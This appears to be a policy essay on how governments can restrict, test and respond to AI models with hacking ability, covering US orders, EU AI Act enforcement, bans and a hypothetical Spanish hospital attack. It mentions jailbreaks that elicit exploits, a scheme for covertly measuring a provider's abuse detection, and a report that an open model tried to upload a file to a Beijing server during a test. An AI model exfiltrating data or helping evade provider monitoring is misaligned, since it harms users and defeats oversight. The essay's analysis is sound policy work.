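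Suppose a tester shows officials a jailbreak that gets a public model to write working exploits for unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. The order should start by naming that capability and a test for it, so that the company knows what to stop. Officials should run the same test on other available models. If a competitor's model can do the same work, the order should cover both companies, and if anyone can download such a model, an order may have little point. Under existing law, Mayer Brown suggests, BIS could publish a temporary control based on technical thresholds, which would apply to every developer. The thresholds would have to measure hacking ability, since China's counts of parameters and calculations can't distinguish a model that writes exploits from one that is merely large.

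A narrow definition also allows a narrow remedy. Risky requests to Fable 5 already went to an older model, so officials could have ordered Anthropic to send all requests to find or exploit software flaws there too. This would have cut some of the help programmers got without affecting translators or accountants. If the jailbreak still got past this wider block, officials could have limited the model to vetted users, and ordered a full shutdown only as a last step.

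The order must also define barred users by facts the provider can check. A company knows which organisations it has vetted and which country an account is registered in, and it can often find out who owns a business customer. Each of these facts can mislead, but the company can act on them the same evening. It could eventually learn nationality from passports, as Anthropic already does for some users, but checking hundreds of millions of users would take far longer, and nationality reveals little about who is a spy. The exemption of 26 June was much easier to follow than the original order because it named organisations and let their foreign employees keep working. A better list would have included vetted foreign defenders such as AISI from the first day.

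**Notice** is more difficult, because a warning to customers also warns attackers. A criminal group given a month's notice could spend it collecting exploits. For the dangerous capability, only a few hours' notice may be safe, provided that vetted defenders keep their access. Customers who use the model for other purposes can have several days to switch to another one, since leaving them connected does little harm. The government should publish the order, its legal basis and its scope at once, and keep only the technique secret.

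Finally, the order needs **a way to end**. Lutnick's June letter applied "until further notice". US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their concerns, but they published no test for deciding when it had. An order could end when government testers fail to reproduce the jailbreak within an agreed number of hours. It could also expire after 30 days unless officials renew it with written reasons that a court can review. It should also end once attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. Open-weight models have been catching up within months, so a year-long order would probably restrict only the people who obey it during its second half.

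## What a government can do about a developer abroad

The US government could order Anthropic to stop serving foreigners because Anthropic is an American company. It has no such power over Alibaba, and Spain has none over either company. If someone attacks Spanish hospitals with a foreign model, Spain can test the model, ask the provider for help, set conditions for selling in Europe, ban the service at home, or pursue the attacker.

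Most countries are in this position with at least one developer. In September 2026, China's intelligence chief, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability (Martin, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, 2026). Chen didn't allege that anyone had used them against China. Two months later, the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint warning about Chinese models.

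### Testing the model from outside

A government can test a foreign model without the developer's permission. CAISI, the US testing centre, has a mandate to assess "adversary AI systems". It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading US models overall. On one set of capture-the-flag tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 32%, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5. Private testers such as Irregular do similar work. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model.

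Testers can run these open-weight models on their own machines, remove the safeguards and repeat a test as often as they like. Testers have much less control over a hosted model. CAISI and AISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights, so they had presumably tested a hosted version. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". CAISI therefore had to estimate the model's overall hacking ability from a single benchmark, which left a wider margin of error than for other models.

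Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, from November 2026, is a closed model that customers can use through an API. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives its price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. A run of 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's tests on The Last Ones, would therefore cost between $150 and $450 before any discounts, which any government can afford.

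Alibaba says it removed training data meant to improve Qwen4-Max's attack skills. A paying tester can measure how well the model hacks, but can't inspect its training data or switch off its safeguards. If the model does badly, the tester may not know whether it lacks the skill or its safeguards limited it.

The tester also can't tell whether Alibaba will serve the same model next week, or whether some customers get a more capable version. With some services, the tester may not know which model answered, since Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding requests to Claude. The tester also can't see the provider's monitoring until the provider blocks a request or closes an account.

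A government could test the monitoring too. Suppose a Spanish laboratory opens 20 ordinary accounts and uses each one to attack its own copy of a hospital network. If Alibaba had a 15% chance of catching each account within a month, independently of the others, the chance of it catching none would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. A month without any closures would therefore be fairly strong evidence that Alibaba catches fewer than 15% of such accounts. The laboratory would have to hide its identity and would probably break Alibaba's terms, but it would learn something about Alibaba's detection rate, which Alibaba doesn't publish.

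### Asking for cooperation

Providers can give governments better access voluntarily. The US testing institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that provided for access to major new models before and after release. AISI has also tested both companies' safeguards before model launches.

No Chinese developer appears to have a comparable public agreement with a Western government. Zhipu came closest in May 2024, when it signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit. The signatories promised to assess their models for severe risks and publish how they do it, but they didn't promise to give any government access to a model. The United States has since restricted Zhipu's purchases of American technology by putting it on the Entity List, so the company has little reason to invite American testers to examine its models.

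Closer cooperation would carry risks for both sides. A Chinese company would show an unreleased model to a rival government, and would probably want Beijing's approval first. The foreign agency would reveal which attacks it tests for. Sharing threat information is also awkward, because Chinese law can compel companies to help the intelligence services, and some of the attackers work for the Chinese state.

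A small request is more likely to succeed. A Spanish response team could send Alibaba the address of an attacker's server and the times of the attack, and ask it to find and close the attacker's account. Alibaba could do this under its own terms of service without sending any evidence abroad. The attacker would lose the account even if the team never learned who they were.

The Chinese government could require more from its companies, but its current rules mostly address other issues. Özcan and colleagues note that China's 2023 measures on generative AI apply to both open and closed models but focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little to stop a foreigner from using a Chinese API to attack a foreign hospital.

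### Conditions for selling in Europe

The EU can demand more than Spain could alone, because few large companies want to lose the European market. The AI Act applies to any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, as *EU Begins Enforcing AI Act, Expanding Oversight of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* explains. A provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU before offering the model there. The representative keeps the technical documentation and deals with the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.

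The strictest duties are for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common way to estimate this number is to multiply the parameters used per token by the number of training tokens, then by six. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters but uses only some of them at a time. If it used 50 billion per token and trained on 36 trillion tokens, the amount Alibaba reported for Qwen3, training would have taken 1.08 × 10²⁵ calculations, just over the threshold. The 50 billion is a guess, but the result suggests that Alibaba would probably have to comply with these duties if it offered the model in the EU.

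Providers of such models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. A voluntary code of practice gives the details. It includes help with cyberattacks among the risks providers must assess, and it sets a two-day deadline for a first report after they learn that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed the code. The first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but no Chinese company.

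The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't investigate, order changes or impose fines until 2 August 2026, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission can now also get access to a model for testing, which could answer some questions that a paying user can't. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Alibaba's revenue was about $137 billion in the year to March 2025, so 3% would be roughly $4 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

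The EU has since postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* points out that the delay doesn't directly affect the powers over model providers. The Commission has started by sending AI companies formal requests for information about their security. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have fined anyone under these rules or ordered a model off the market.

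The AI Office may also be too small for the job. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) says the new powers could worsen the Commission's already tense relations with large American companies.

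The duty to report incidents is of limited use to an attacked hospital, because Alibaba can report its model's part in an attack only if it knows about it, and the report goes to regulators, not to the hospital. The duty to reduce risks could help more. If Alibaba uses the same safeguards everywhere, an improvement made for the Commission would also apply to an attacker in Brazil. But Alibaba could limit the better safeguards to Europe, or not offer the model there at all.

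### Banning the service at home

Several governments have banned or restricted Chinese AI services. In early 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, and Australia banned the company's products from federal government devices. China's 2023 generative AI measures similarly require regulators to have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules.

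A ban can protect the country's own users. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said in October that one of Alibaba's open models had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test, according to Stan. A ministry has good reason to keep its documents away from a service that might do that. A ban can also prevent dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove years after a 2012 warning. The committee adds that models are harder to trace because a company can download, adapt and rename them. A closed service is easier to ban than a downloadable model because its traffic has to reach the provider or a reseller.

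But a ban does almost nothing to stop an attack from abroad. If Spain blocked Qwen4-Max, an attacker in Brazil could still send requests to Alibaba and run the resulting commands against a Spanish hospital. Spain would see only the commands arriving at the hospital. To stop the requests to Alibaba, it would need help from Brazil, Alibaba or a network company between them.

A ban can even make the attacker harder to catch. European authorities have some leverage over a provider that sells in the EU, because it has a representative, customers and revenue there. They lose much of that leverage if the provider leaves the market. So conditions are usually the better choice for dealing with attackers, while a ban makes more sense for protecting sensitive data.

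### Police work and sanctions

Spain can prosecute someone who hacks a Spanish hospital from abroad, but it usually needs another country to arrest the suspect. Prosecuting the model's provider is much harder because selling access to a model that somebody misuses is not normally a crime. Prosecutors would have to show that the company knowingly helped.

Investigators may have little evidence to work with, as a recent case shows. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several South Korean banks and other financial companies. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the breaches exposed the personal data of at least 68,000 people at seven or more institutions.

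The security firm CrowdStrike thinks the attacker was a Chinese speaker who wanted money, as Lee reports in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (2026). The attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese tool for automated security testing, mainly with DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. In separate sessions, the attacker ran Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and the American model Grok 4.6 through Claude Code. Korean police might therefore need records from companies in both China and the United States. DeepSeek and Zhipu might have no records, because both companies publish the weights of their main models and the attacker could have run copies elsewhere.

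The police had identified 28 network addresses, but the attacker used most of them to hide their tracks. A better clue came from a session in which the attacker asked for help with a security researcher's résumé, giving an age of 26, a university and a city in Guangdong. The attacker had first entered a birth date that implied an age of 19, so some of these details may be false. The man in Addis Ababa who hacked at least 14 companies edited his résumé on a server he had broken into, which gave investigators his full name, according to Uren. Both attackers were careless, and investigators would depend more on the provider if an attacker were more careful.

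After the bank attacks, ARTEX's developer closed the agent's source code and said there would be no further versions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack* (2026). That doesn't affect copies people already have.

Police can also shut down the servers and malware that attackers rely on, without help from an AI company. In June, an international police effort called Operation Endgame took down 106 servers and domains behind a criminal network called SocGholish. Uren compares this work to mowing a lawn, because criminal services often return after a takedown. One malware service returned within three months and another within six. He still thinks the work is worthwhile, because criminals lose time and trust each other less.

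**Sanctions** on attackers can freeze their money and stop them travelling. The EU has had a sanctions system for cyberattacks since 2019, and its first list, in 2020, included two Chinese citizens and a Chinese company. The system also covers those who provide technical support for an attack, so the EU could in theory use it against an AI provider. To do so fairly, it would need evidence that the provider was more than careless, which would probably be in the provider's own records.

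Zhipu's experience suggests that trade restrictions don't stop a developer from improving its models. The company was already on the Entity List when it went public in Hong Kong in January 2026, with a market value that CAISI puts at $7 billion, and it later released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. The Entity List limits what Zhipu can buy from the United States, but it doesn't stop foreigners from using Zhipu's models.

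### A Spanish hospital and a Chinese model

Suppose a criminal in Brazil uses Qwen4-Max to break into a hospital in Valencia. The criminal spends two weeks preparing, then locks the appointment system and demands a ransom. The hospital's logs lead to a rented server in the Netherlands. A Spanish judge uses the EU's new procedure to order the hosting company to hand over its data within ten days. Five days after that, on the fifteenth day after the attack, investigators find an API key for Qwen4-Max in the files.

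If Alibaba kept its logs for 30 days, as OpenAI does for API customers, the first records of the preparation would expire the next day. The records of the attack would last another two weeks. Investigators would have to get Alibaba to preserve all these records immediately.

Alibaba, or one of its subsidiaries, holds the logs of the requests and answers. Its cloud business serves many foreign customers through a company in Singapore, so the logs might be in Singapore, China or somewhere else. Finding out where could take several of the remaining days.

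The judge could try the same EU order on Alibaba, if the order covers companies that serve AI models. But Chinese law forbids companies to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Alibaba could object on that ground, and a Spanish court would then have to decide whether to insist. The threat of a fine might persuade Alibaba to settle, but the dispute could take months.

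Spain could instead use its 2005 legal assistance treaty with China. A request about a politically sensitive case could take longer than the usual ten months, or fail. China can refuse a request it thinks would harm its sovereignty or security. If the criminal turned out to work for a Chinese agency, Spain would have little reason to expect an answer.

If the criminal had used an OpenAI model, Spain would have to deal with OpenAI's American company, and would have better options than it would with Alibaba.

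| Request | Alibaba | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency disclosure | Depends on Alibaba and possibly on Chinese approval | Possible quickly if patients are in danger |
| Preserving the logs | EU order if the service is covered; otherwise a request through official channels | 90 days, with one extension of 90 days |
| EU order for the data | Ten days on paper; Chinese law may block it | Ten days on paper; US law may block the text of conversations |
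| Treaty request | Perhaps ten months or longer, with a real chance of refusal | About ten months on average |

Spain, Brazil and the United States, but not China, also belong to the Budapest Convention, a cybercrime treaty whose members each keep a contact point open day and night. Spain could use these contact points to ask the United States to have the logs preserved while the formal request goes through.

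The American case is better for Spain, but the formal request could still arrive after the preserved logs expire, unless American prosecutors get a court order first. Neither case restores the hospital's appointment system. To do that, its technicians need backups and the information on the Dutch server, which they could have within days.

### Depending on a foreign model

Governments outside the United States learned in June 2026 that a US order could cut off their access to an American model within hours, but their public response was muted. Ten days after the order, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint warning about AI. IBTimes UK's *Five Eyes Sounds Alarm Over AI Threat* reported the two events together, but the agencies didn't mention the order. They urged organisations to use AI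 for defence while citizens of four of the five countries could not use two of the best models.

The European Commission has been pushing for technological independence, as Help Net Security notes, but it started before June, so the push is weak evidence of a reaction to the order. South Korea's financial regulators have been discussing since June whether to let banks use more outside AI services for security, and the cut-off doesn't seem to have changed their minds.

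A sensible precaution is for the government to keep a downloaded open-weight model on its own servers as a reserve. These models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a response team that lost access to Claude could keep doing much of its work. But the most capable open-weight models are Chinese, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss. The team could reduce that risk by running the model on machines with no internet connection, which works well for studying malware but less well for monitoring a live network.

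Some governments also want to use these models for their own hacking. Foreign providers' published terms mostly prohibit this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's cyber programmes both require users to have permission to test a target, which rules out breaking into a Russian intelligence server, for example. A provider could agree to different terms with a particular government, but it would most likely do so with its own, and Anthropic has refused to allow some military uses even for the Pentagon.

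Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the developer's terms. If a French agency used an American model to attack a foreign ministry, the American company could see the target and the method in the agency's requests. An agency that wants to keep such an operation secret will probably run a model itself, as some Chinese propaganda units already do.

### Faster defence

A government can also help its organisations withstand attacks, whichever model the attacker uses. In Five Eyes cyber security agencies' *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), the agencies warned that AI would transform both attack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote. They recommended five steps, which they admitted were not new:

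- disconnect systems that don't need to be reachable from outside;
- install security updates faster;
- deal with old systems that no longer get updates;
- limit who can reach critical systems, and check logins properly;
- practise responding to a break-in before one happens.

Uren takes the warning to mean that the agencies have given up on keeping dangerous models from attackers. That reading goes further than the text, which doesn't discuss restrictions on models. The agencies could believe that restrictions delay attackers and still want organisations to use the delay well.

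The advice suits the attacks on record, many of which relied on stolen passwords or unpatched software. But the agencies offered no money and set no deadlines. A hospital may have a working scanner that runs on software its maker no longer updates, and replacing it could cost more than the hospital spends on security in a year. Isolating the scanner from the rest of the network is much cheaper. A government that wants quick results could pay first for that kind of work and for backups that an intruder can't reach.

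South Korea shows what can happen when defences lag. After the bank attacks, Lee Eog-weon, the country's top financial regulator, acknowledged that the response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". *Banks race to ramp up AI defenses as deposits fall after cyberattacks* (Park, 2026) reports that demand deposits at the five largest banks fell about 3% in 11 days, from 675.5 trillion won to 655.4 trillion. The attacks may not explain all of the drop, because such deposits also rise and fall for other reasons.

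Some Korean banks had begun using AI for defence before the attacks. The Korea Times (2026) reported in July that Woori Financial Group had launched an AI tool in May to look for weaknesses as a hired hacker would and speed up security checks. A Korean rule that makes banks keep their internal networks separate from outside ones limits wider use of AI. The government is considering relaxing the rule, because Lee thinks only AI can keep up with AI attacks. Relaxing it would let banks find their weaknesses sooner, but it would also add the kind of connections that the Five Eyes agencies want organisations to remove. An exception only for approved security tools, with access limited to the systems they are checking, would carry less risk than relaxing the rule for everything.
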